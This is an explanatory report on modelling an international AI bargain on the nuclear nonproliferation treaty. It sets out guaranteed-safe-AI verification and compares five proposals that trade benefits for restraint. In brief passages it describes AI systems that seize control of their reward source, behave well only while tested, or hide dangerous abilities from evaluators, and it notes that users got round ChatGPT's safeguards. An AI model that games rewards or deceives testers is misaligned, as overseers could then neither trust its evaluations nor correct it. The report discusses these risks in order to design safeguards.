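# The nuclear nonproliferation bargain as a model for trading safe AI benefits for restraint

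## The nuclear bargain and the AI bargain modelled on it

In the nuclear nonproliferation bargain, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let inspectors into their nuclear industry. In return, states that have nuclear technology promise to help them with nuclear power, medicine and research. The idea goes back to Atoms for Peace, a policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology under controls, which US President Dwight Eisenhower announced in December 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it, followed in 1957. The bargain took its lasting legal form in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Nearly every state now belongs to the treaty, though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The exchange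 is usually called the peaceful-use bargain, or the grand bargain when the nuclear powers' promise to disarm is counted as part of it.

In the 2020s, several researchers proposed a similar trade for artificial intelligence. They worry about AI systems that act autonomously and that nobody has shown to be safe. States and firms would hold back from such systems and in return receive the benefits of AI that is demonstrably safe or too limited to do great harm. Whether nuclear history supports this idea depends on how the nuclear bargain works and which parts of it have a counterpart in AI.

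### Materials that serve reactors and bombs alike

Nuclear reactors and weapons both get their energy from splitting heavy atoms, and both need fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Mined uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the fissile kind, and most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent. Enrichment raises that share, usually in fast-spinning centrifuges. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90 per cent, which the same kind of plant can produce. Most of the effort comes in the early stages, so a country that can enrich its own reactor fuel can already do most of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium.

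Plutonium is obtained differently. A running reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel until it is chemically separated, a process called reprocessing. Some countries reprocess spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, but the separated plutonium can also be used in a bomb. A civilian programme also trains physicists, chemists and engineers whom a weapons programme could employ.

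Still, civilian and military nuclear technology overlap only in part. A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, and a country can run one for decades on imported fuel without enriching or reprocessing anything. The danger is concentrated in enrichment and reprocessing plants and in fissile material, which is scarce, physical and radioactive. Safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, depend on this. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare their findings with the state's records to check that nothing has been diverted to a weapons programme.

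### What the parties to the NPT owe each other

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published online by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has two classes of member. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that definition: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

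The non-nuclear-weapon states have the more exact duties. Under Article II they may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device, or seek help in making one. Under Article III they must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The original members had to open talks with the agency within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and each agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. The nuclear-weapon states may not hand over weapons or help others to get them, but they have no matching duty to accept inspection. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate "in good faith" towards an end to the arms race and disarmament, but sets no deadline.

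The benefits are mainly set out in Article IV. Every party keeps an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as it observes the ban on weapons. All parties also agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and those that can must help others, with regard for poorer regions. The negotiators set no amounts or timetable.

Article V of the treaty is little known but important, because it offered non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of a technology without giving them the technology itself. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. A nuclear device for excavation is effectively a bomb, so these states could not own one. The treaty instead offered them the explosions as a service, provided through an international body at a price that excluded research costs.

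A party can also withdraw under Article X, on three months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Otherwise its promises have no end date, because the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

Half a century later, the members still disagree about whether each side has kept its word. They meet periodically to review the treaty. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the latest meeting deadlocked over Iran, much as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had each broken down over a single regional issue. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), writing for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. But a failed conference does not release any state from the treaty, and most states have so far chosen to keep the bargain.

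### General agents and guaranteed safe AI

In the AI bargain, participants would forgo unverified general agents. A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals across many domains by taking actions with little human direction. A program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays does not qualify. A system comes much closer if it can take a loosely worded goal, write software, send messages, spend money and revise its plans as it goes.

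*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) summarises why such systems might become dangerous as they grow more capable. Designers struggle to write down a goal that matches what they mean. Even if they write down the right goal, a system may learn something else, such as how to take control of whatever issues its rewards. If its interests then conflict with people's, being more intelligent would give it a large advantage.

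Developers mostly deal with this by testing their models and by red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke bad behaviour. Testing cannot show that no faults remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Test results also hold only for conditions like those of the test. A driverless car that covers a million miles without anyone stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles, but that estimate may no longer hold if other drivers learn to drive aggressively around driverless cars. A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only until the test ends.

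Their alternative is guaranteed safe AI, an approach in which a verifier gives a quantified assurance that an AI system meets a stated safety specification, relative to a model of the world. An electricity grid makes a convenient example. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists grid balancing among the early uses. Imagine a neural network that decides from minute to minute which power stations and batteries feed the grid. The approach has three parts:

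- The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen as a result of anything the network does. Here it would contain equations for how the grid's frequency responds to supply and demand, along with ranges for the weather, for consumption and for broken equipment.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of the frequency leaving its permitted band during the next day stay below one in a million.
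- The verifier establishes whether the network meets the specification if the world model is right. Its output may be a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or some weaker estimate that improves with more computation.

This does not require anyone to understand the network's inner workings, and the proof can come from another, untrusted AI, provided that a small, simple checker can confirm it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, uses the grid as an example. A complete proof that the network keeps the grid stable may be infeasible, but a "certificate" can take its place. The classic kind is a Lyapunov function, which works rather like a measure of height. If every permitted change takes the system downhill, the system must settle at the bottom. AI does the hard work of finding such a function, which is then easy to check.

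The assurance is limited by the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the specification should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in 100,000, that minimum is about 99.98 per cent over a day but only about 92 per cent over a year. They therefore advise approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again, watching for signs that the model has gone wrong, and keeping a simpler backup controller ready.

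"Verified AI" here means an AI system or output that carries this kind of assurance. The method suits grids because engineers already know what a stable grid looks like. A rule such as "never give harmful advice" is much harder to express mathematically, and how far verification can extend beyond well-understood machinery remains an open problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the method has political value, because parties that distrust each other can all check the same certificate against the same published specification. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which states could ratify because each could verify that the others were not using civilian activities for military ends. The comparison holds only in part, because a certificate shows that one declared system meets its specification, whereas nuclear inspectors also look for undeclared plants.

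### Why proponents of verification want restraint

Assurances like these take years to develop, and deploying an unverified agent is quicker. A developer who waits loses income, and perhaps the lead, to a rival who does not. If the rival's agent causes a catastrophe, both suffer. Developers therefore have reason to hold back together, but they need something that makes holding back bearable.

Dalrymple's 2024 plan was for the main players to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until those systems could defend society against rogue AI. He thought it would then be safe to release superhuman agents in full. He also thought the players could rationally agree to this if the wait were shorter than fifteen years and if verified systems delivered more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. Both figures come from a deliberately simple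 game-theoretic model with assumed inputs, so they are better read as rough conditions for agreement than as forecasts. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an earlier sketch published under Dalrymple's pen name, davidad, described the aim as ending the "acute risk period" by ethical means, with a stop-gap AI that holds off catastrophe while people work out harder questions. Restraint under this plan is temporary, unlike the non-nuclear-weapon states' open-ended promise under the NPT.

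In the AI bargain, states and firms promise to forgo general agents whose safety nobody has verified, and in return they receive the benefits of AI that is verified or narrowly bounded. Proposals differ over who would join, what they would get and who would check.

ARIA no longer plans around such a deal. In the interview ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected at the time. Ammann, who took over as programme director, writes in the 2026 plan that timely international consensus on verifying powerful AI before its release has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to fast progress, which had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI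 might not become openly available. ARIA still funds the verification tools through a £59 million programme, with cybersecurity as the first use. Its change of plan doesn't refute the bargain, but it is significant that people who wanted the bargain and had money to pursue it judged that the opportunity was shrinking.

### What a comparison between AI and nuclear technology can teach

Scholars have been drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history for about a decade. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up the reference lists of those she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to cover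 Cold War arms races. She excluded works that invoke the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendations, or propose only that existing law cover particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons. These rules are sensible for collecting lessons, but they would exclude an author who studied the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend, so the 43 works can't be used to estimate how often the analogy fails.

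Hatz sorts them by the problem they address:

- Early development and governance of transformative technologies. These works start from the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at control. The Baruch Plan, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, is the standard cautionary tale, because the Soviet Union saw in it a way to cement American dominance.
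- International security risks and strategy. Here authors borrow ideas such as deterrence, or adapt controls on fissile material into controls on advanced chips.
- International institutions and agreements. The IAEA is the favourite model, though most authors who discuss it also stress that software is far harder to monitor than nuclear material.
- Domestic safety regulation. This newer group looks to the rules for nuclear power plants, on matters such as liability and the reporting of accidents.

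Proposals to trade benefits for restraint turn up in the two international groups, and none of the four is devoted to them.

Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology used across the whole economy and developed mainly by private firms. They add that software is intangible and changes fast, and that no event has produced a shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that they prove less than the critics think, because several uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be alike. The analogy supplies a vocabulary for strategic problems. It also provides warnings, since it is instructive to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why. Finally, it makes bold proposals respectable, because statesmen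 in the 1940s seriously discussed handing the most powerful technology of their time to an international authority.

The argument is persuasive for those three uses. But advocates of the AI bargain use the precedent in a fourth way, as an existing arrangement to adapt, and Hatz herself says that directly transferring a policy requires close similarity. The two cases need to be similar only in the features that made the nuclear exchange workable. For example, the fact that chips are not radioactive matters only if radioactivity was what let inspectors find nuclear material.

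### Four conditions for trading benefits for restraint

Four conditions seem necessary for any trade of this kind, nuclear or otherwise. We devised them for this report, without authority from a treaty or the literature, and use them in later sections to assess the evidence.

1. The parties can separate the benefit from the danger. A state can have electricity from a reactor without owning an enrichment plant. The question for AI is whether people can have a system's useful work without also acquiring the abilities that make an unverified general agent dangerous.
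2. Someone can check compliance. Fissile material is scarce and physical, so inspectors can account for it. AI's nearest counterpart is compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.
3. Suppliers can withhold the benefit from those who do not comply. Under Article III of the NPT, parties may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards. An AI version needs a benefit that outsiders cannot simply copy, build or get from someone else.
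4. Each side keeps a reason to honour the deal. The recipient has to go on preferring the benefits to the thing it gave up, and the supplier has to go on delivering after it has the promise in hand.

The nuclear bargain does not meet all four conditions cleanly. Enrichment makes the benefit hard to separate from the danger, and the regime relies on inspection to compensate. Article III requires safeguards on the supplied material but does not require the buyer to belong to the NPT, so on the text alone a state outside the treaty could still buy. Article X allows a state to build up a civilian industry as a member in good standing and then withdraw with three months' notice.

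A weakness in one part of the arrangement can therefore be tolerable if another part is strong enough to compensate, but some weaknesses cannot be offset this way. If a developer publishes a powerful model with open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify, even perfect inspection would not restore the supplier's leverage, because anyone can get the model without promising anything in return. Leverage also depends on the form of the benefit. Reactor fuel runs out and the customer has to come back for more, which gives both sides a reason to keep cooperating. If a technology is instead handed over once and for all, the supplier has nothing further to withhold.

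## What the written AI proposals would trade

Since 2024, researchers have published at least five proposals in which states would gain something by holding back from dangerous AI. All five draw on the nuclear bargain, but they differ widely in what states would exchange, and none makes verified AI the main benefit.

### Chips for states that regulate

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) started from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. He proposed a club of states, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would make three commitments. They would hold frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, to common safety standards. They would share the benefits of safe frontier AI, particularly with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also act together to keep high-risk AI, and the chips needed to build it, from states outside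 the club.

The restraint would be fairly mild. O'Keefe would let each country's own laws govern models that lack dangerous capabilities, and he expects developers could still deploy many dangerous models with safeguards. A member would accept rules on how it builds frontier AI, whereas a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT gives up the bomb altogether.

In return, members could choose among subsidised access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, support for building local expertise, and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to take the lead in writing this part of the agreement. He thinks the benefits have to be generous, because some people in the Global South feel that the IAEA's assistance fell short of its promises, and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. But he warns that a state could accept chips or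 model weights (the learned parameters that make a model work), then leave the agreement and keep them.

O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Under his plan, states would negotiate standards, a central organisation would publish them, and each government would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts and other members would check compliance, backed by the intelligence services of powerful members. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe says this club of states could at first look much like COCOM, the committee through which Western allies coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. COCOM was more exclusive than the NPT, which almost any state could join. He leaves open whether China should be a member, and concedes that the scheme would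 be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) ties access to chips more directly to regulation. An International AI Agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, a country without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Governments would apply the same principle at home, so a company that refused oversight could not assemble enough chips for a frontier training run. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote research, access and the sharing of benefits.

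Belfield chose chips because so few firms make them. Many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each export-controlled dual-use nuclear good has six to 59 manufacturers. He assumes that better AI will continue to require much more compute, and acknowledges that his scheme would be much less useful if it did not.

Both proposals share the weakness that chips can be used for safe or dangerous AI. The chips that run a hospital's diagnostic software can also help train an unverified general agent, much as one enrichment plant can supply both reactors and bombs. O'Keefe compares AI chips with highly enriched uranium, but says they have a far wider range of harmless uses. Each member's regulator would therefore have to allow the safe uses and prevent the dangerous ones. O'Keefe expects this to work best where private firms do most of the development, because a government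 may be lenient towards a national champion and even more lenient towards its own military projects.

### Paying a rival to stop

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* builds on O'Keefe's idea but treats benefits as a bargaining tool for the US government. It contains no draft agreement, but one of its suggestions is that the United States give rival states narrow AI models that are "defence-dominant", meaning they help defenders more than attackers. In return, the rivals would credibly promise to stop certain kinds of high-risk AI development and to refrain from, for example, stealing the weights of American models. Allies would get a different deal. Taiwan, for instance, might receive more protection and money in exchange for secure chip supplies and stricter export controls on competitors.

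Justen wants to protect the American lead so that US developers can slow down and work on safety without being overtaken. The rival would stop while the United States continued, perhaps more carefully. This resembles the NPT's division between states that may keep nuclear weapons and states that may not, except that the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

Justen sorts the possible payments into four groups, which overlap:

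- Money and resources include aid, energy, infrastructure and shares in funds that profit from AI.
- Frontier AI benefits are mainly monitored access to advanced American models.
- "Seats at the table" let other states help to design safety tests or advise on whether to release a model.
- National security benefits range from defences against biological weapons to protection in a war.

Claire Dennis and colleagues, in a 2025 report on international benefit sharing, divide the benefits more simply into resources for building AI, access to AI systems, and a share of the money made from AI. This division is useful for a bargain over restraint because resources such as chips and data make the recipient a stronger AI developer, while access makes it a customer. Money has neither effect unless the recipient spends it on AI.

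Access also gives the supplier the most control. Justen points out that the United States could offer models one to three generations behind its best and train them to refuse dangerous requests. It could also limit their speed, monitor their use and cut off access at any time. A country that received the weights would be free of most of these controls.

Recipients have reason to distrust a benefit that the supplier can cut off. If China stopped its most advanced AI work in exchange for access to American models, the United States could later cut off that access and leave China with nothing. Justen therefore doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to make such a large concession. The United States might also have to share power, for example by handing over model weights or granting China a veto over how the United States uses its most advanced systems. That would reassure China, but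 the weights would also help China resume its own programme if the deal failed.

Justen suggests some ways to build trust. China could halt its programme without dismantling it and restart if the United States broke its word. Each country could also deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit it by cheating. Justen fears that these measures would stop working if one country neared a lead so large that it could break any promise with little consequence. Rewarding restraint also gives states a reason to speed up their AI programmes so that they have something to bargain with.

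### A halt that leaves present AI in use

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, wants a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains MIRI's full draft. Every party would give up developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They would also give up the research and large training runs that lead towards it, and accept monitoring of their AI chips.

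Unlike the NPT, the draft makes no exception for states that are already ahead. Scher and colleagues argue that it can't, because a single success anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if China paused too. They admit that under their plan the United States would lose its technological lead and everyone would go without some useful AI.

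Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, states could keep using existing AI. The technical body that runs the agreement could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even if they needed large training runs. The preamble is modeled on the NPT's, which promises members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to get them to join.

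The promise to leave existing AI alone is a weaker inducement than it may seem. Many existing models have open weights, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could stop people from using them, so a country that stayed out would keep those models too. The main things the coalition could give or refuse are chips and the right to use them, so the MIRI draft relies on much the same incentive as O'Keefe and Belfield do.

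Control would rest with an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council could initiate action only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of who matters in AI, and they expect the council to grow. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of MIRI's ideas, gives the council 15 seats. Five go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries, and most decisions need a majority. Smaller states would find this version easier to accept, but the United States and China would find it harder because other countries could outvote them.

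Neither version lets a state decline without penalty. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If they pursued superintelligence anyway, parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage their data centres or destroy the hardware by military force. A state that refuses the NPT forgoes some help, but the treaty authorises nothing comparable to these measures. Describing MIRI's draft only as a trade is therefore misleading, because the threat would matter more than the benefits to many countries.

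The halt would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that states lift it only after researchers have spent years building a record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

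### Slower progress with shared research

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project in which states slow AI down without stopping it for good. It presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

An unofficial digest, *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, gives the main terms. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the world pauses the training of new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, so other states can see a dangerous project and object to it. The companies keep their weights private, because a secret project could use published weights and anyone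 could remove their safeguards.

The benefit is therefore knowledge and time to use it. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The United States gives up its secrecy and much of its lead in return for escaping a race that Kokotajlo and colleagues expect to end in extinction or in a tiny group controlling the world. They reject a permanent pause because treaties rarely last. They argue that if one collapsed after a decade or so, the race might resume in worse conditions.

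To deter either side from breaking the deal, each power builds its new data centres in a country that its rival could easily invade. China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia. The hosts receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese centres, but China would destroy the centres first. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

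They give much less detail on how states would settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators do not. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. In general, the world bans whatever most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements so that they don't have to settle every dispute by raw power. It also questions the deterrent, because no instrument can show that an AI project has become dangerous the way radar can show that an enemy has launched missiles. A country that depended less on chips might also trigger the destruction just to hurt its rival.

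One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and still thought that muddling through with open research would improve on the present. That may be true, but the omission is serious. The NPT's ban covers nuclear explosives, which its negotiators could name in advance. The parties to an AI agreement would have to keep deciding what it prohibits as new techniques appear, so the decision procedure would be one of its most important terms.

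Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but are also the concessions Washington would be most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The same objection applies to Justen's offer to rivals, which openly aims to preserve that lead.

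### The terms compared

| Proposal | What participants get | What they give up | Who decides | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Chips, access to AI models, technical help, cash | Freedom to build or deploy frontier AI outside common safety standards | Member states negotiate standards and national regulators apply them | No frontier chips, and no high-risk models except on members' terms |
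| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Advanced chips | Unregulated frontier training | An international agency certifies national rules | No imports of advanced chips |
| Offer to rivals (Justen) | Defensive narrow AI, perhaps with other benefits or a share of power | Certain high-risk AI development | Left open, though the US makes the offer | No benefits, and possibly tighter sanctions and export controls |
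| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Continued use of existing AI, supervised chips, security | Research and training that lead towards superintelligence | The US and China, each with a veto | No AI chips, then sanctions and, in the last resort, force |
| Plan A (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Other countries' AI research and time to catch up | Secrecy and a quick route to superintelligence | Bargaining between states, chiefly the US and China | If the deal collapses, both powers lose the data centres they built abroad |

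O'Keefe's wording comes closest to an offer of verified AI, since members would share the benefits of "safe" frontier systems. But under his proposal, a model would count as safe if tests found no dangerous capabilities or if its safeguards seemed adequate. Justen prefers narrow models partly because they are easier to evaluate. Scher and colleagues accept existing AI because they think it is too weak to be a catastrophic threat. None of these proposals requires a supplier to provide a system, or its output, with a quantified assurance that it meets a published specification.

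A bargain over verified AI therefore has to combine parts of several texts. Dalrymple's 2024 plan for ARIA provides the assurance and the time limit on restraint. O'Keefe and Justen describe ways to deliver benefits to other countries. Belfield makes supply depend on a certificate, though it covers a country's regulations rather than an AI system. Scher and colleagues write the prohibition. Combining them would raise questions that the five proposals leave unanswered, such as who would choose the safety specification and what the supplier would owe if verified AI proved less useful than promised.

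ARIA is unlikely to answer them soon, since it no longer plans around such a deal.

### Promises that depend on what AI can do

Most of these proposals would require states to make large sacrifices before agreeing on how near the danger is. Hatz and a co-author have suggested if-then commitments instead, in which states agree in advance on what they will do if AI reaches a specified level of ability, called a capability trigger. For example, the trigger might be a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If tests found that ability, the developer would have to keep the model offline until it had stronger security and safeguards.

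This approach is attractive because governments with different forecasts can sign the same text. A government that thinks such a model is decades away expects to give up nothing for a long time, so it needs little in return for joining. The text also gives governments that expect the model within two years a plan that is ready to use. O'Keefe's proposal already works partly this way, because a model's test results determine which rules apply to it.

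The trigger is hard to notice in time. Belfield observes that people often learn what a system can do only after its developers have trained or even released it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI by its capabilities, but they settle for limits on computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. A model that detects a test may also hide the ability the test is meant to find.

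Setting the trigger well below the dangerous level would reduce these risks, but it would also stop some harmless systems. Even then, if-then commitments would only postpone the argument over compensation. The leading country would probably reach the trigger first, and it would have to stop just when its lead looked most valuable. Other states would need to have agreed by then on what, if anything, they would give it in return.

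### Where governments stood in late 2026

Governments have adopted none of the five proposals, though some now support parts of them. On 22 September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, the Dutch government published a joint call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these leaders and ministers want companies to test frontier models before release and to admit qualified outside experts. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Convening states at a threshold resembles an if-then commitment, but a meeting is a much weaker response than a duty to stop.

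The signatories also want every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and they warn against widening the gap between nations in who benefits from AI. These aims would cover part of the benefits side of a bargain. But the countries that could supply most of those benefits did not sign. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all absent. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

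*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), issued for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, describes the same week and puts the number of countries at 22. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that they favoured international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

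Trump's position rules out most of what O'Keefe, Belfield and MIRI propose, at least for now, but it has not prevented direct dealings with China. Days after the speech, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that the White House expected the new dialogue to meet by November.

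Some analysts would keep such talks separate from any bargain. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in July for a modest exchange of technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI to make weapons. They would leave export controls and access to American models off the agenda. Their approach may be the easiest to start, but it would exclude the two things the United States can most readily trade.

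Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, and Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The pledge covers only military decisions and does not limit what either country may build.

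The United States has been more willing to discuss benefits separately from restraint. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that in October the country and 16 others endorsed an initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI and widen researchers' access to advanced computing. Those aims are close to the benefits that O'Keefe and Belfield would offer, and a supplier that gives such access without conditions has less to bargain with later.

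Within the United States, the administration has turned to the AI companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Such auditors could eventually do some of the outside checking that an AI bargain needs, but for now the companies choose and pay them.

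## What the treaty record shows was promised

The AI proposals borrow from both Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech and the NPT, but the speech and the treaty contained quite different offers. In 1953 Eisenhower asked the nuclear powers to give something up and asked nothing of the countries that would benefit, while the 1968 NPT placed most of the sacrifice on the countries without weapons.

### Eisenhower's bank of fissile material

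By the time Eisenhower addressed the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly. He told the delegates that Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union already had the secret of the bomb and that other countries would eventually learn it, "possibly all others". He added that even a vast lead in weapons would not by itself prevent a surprise attack.

Eisenhower's speech, which the Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* (1953) reproduces in full, proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and the other governments "principally involved" contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard this "bank of fissionable material" and allocate it to medicine, farming and especially electricity for countries short of power. Each contribution would leave less material for bombs. Eisenhower conceded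 that the first contributions would be small, but governments could make them without first agreeing on worldwide inspection, because the agency could weigh what it received without inspecting weapons plants.

The superpowers never contributed enough to the bank to make it important. The United States mostly made agreements with individual countries and supplied research reactors and fuel on its own terms. A US official said in a speech around the time of the agency's founding that Washington had negotiated atomic cooperation agreements with 39 nations. The speech is in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human-rights group.

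A government that supplies reactors directly can choose its customers and win contracts for its own industry. It loses much of that influence if it contributes to a shared pool instead. A country asked to put chips or access to its AI models into an international pool would have the same reason to prefer direct deals.

### An agency with two jobs

The IAEA that opened in 1957 was therefore much less of a bank than Eisenhower had proposed. Its founders combined promotion and inspection in one body. *Can a dual mandate be a model* (Law and Ho, 2023) considers what AI governance could learn from this combination.

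Sharing nuclear technology and inspecting its use can support each other. Roberts (2019), in *AI for Peace*, argues that the offer of peaceful technology encouraged countries to open themselves to inspection, and he proposes sharing AI for farming and medicine on similar terms. Governments are more likely to admit an agency that brings reactor training and cancer treatment than one that only brings inspectors. But the agency also has to be suspicious of the countries it helps, and a finding of misuse may embarrass the officials who approved the help. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s, when Congress split it up, partly because critics thought it favored the industry too much.

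This conflict could be worse for an AI agency. If it certified a model as safe and then promoted it in dozens of countries, it would have a strong incentive to doubt later evidence that the model was dangerous. Having separate bodies certify and distribute models would reduce the problem, but the certifiers would then have less to offer the governments they inspect.

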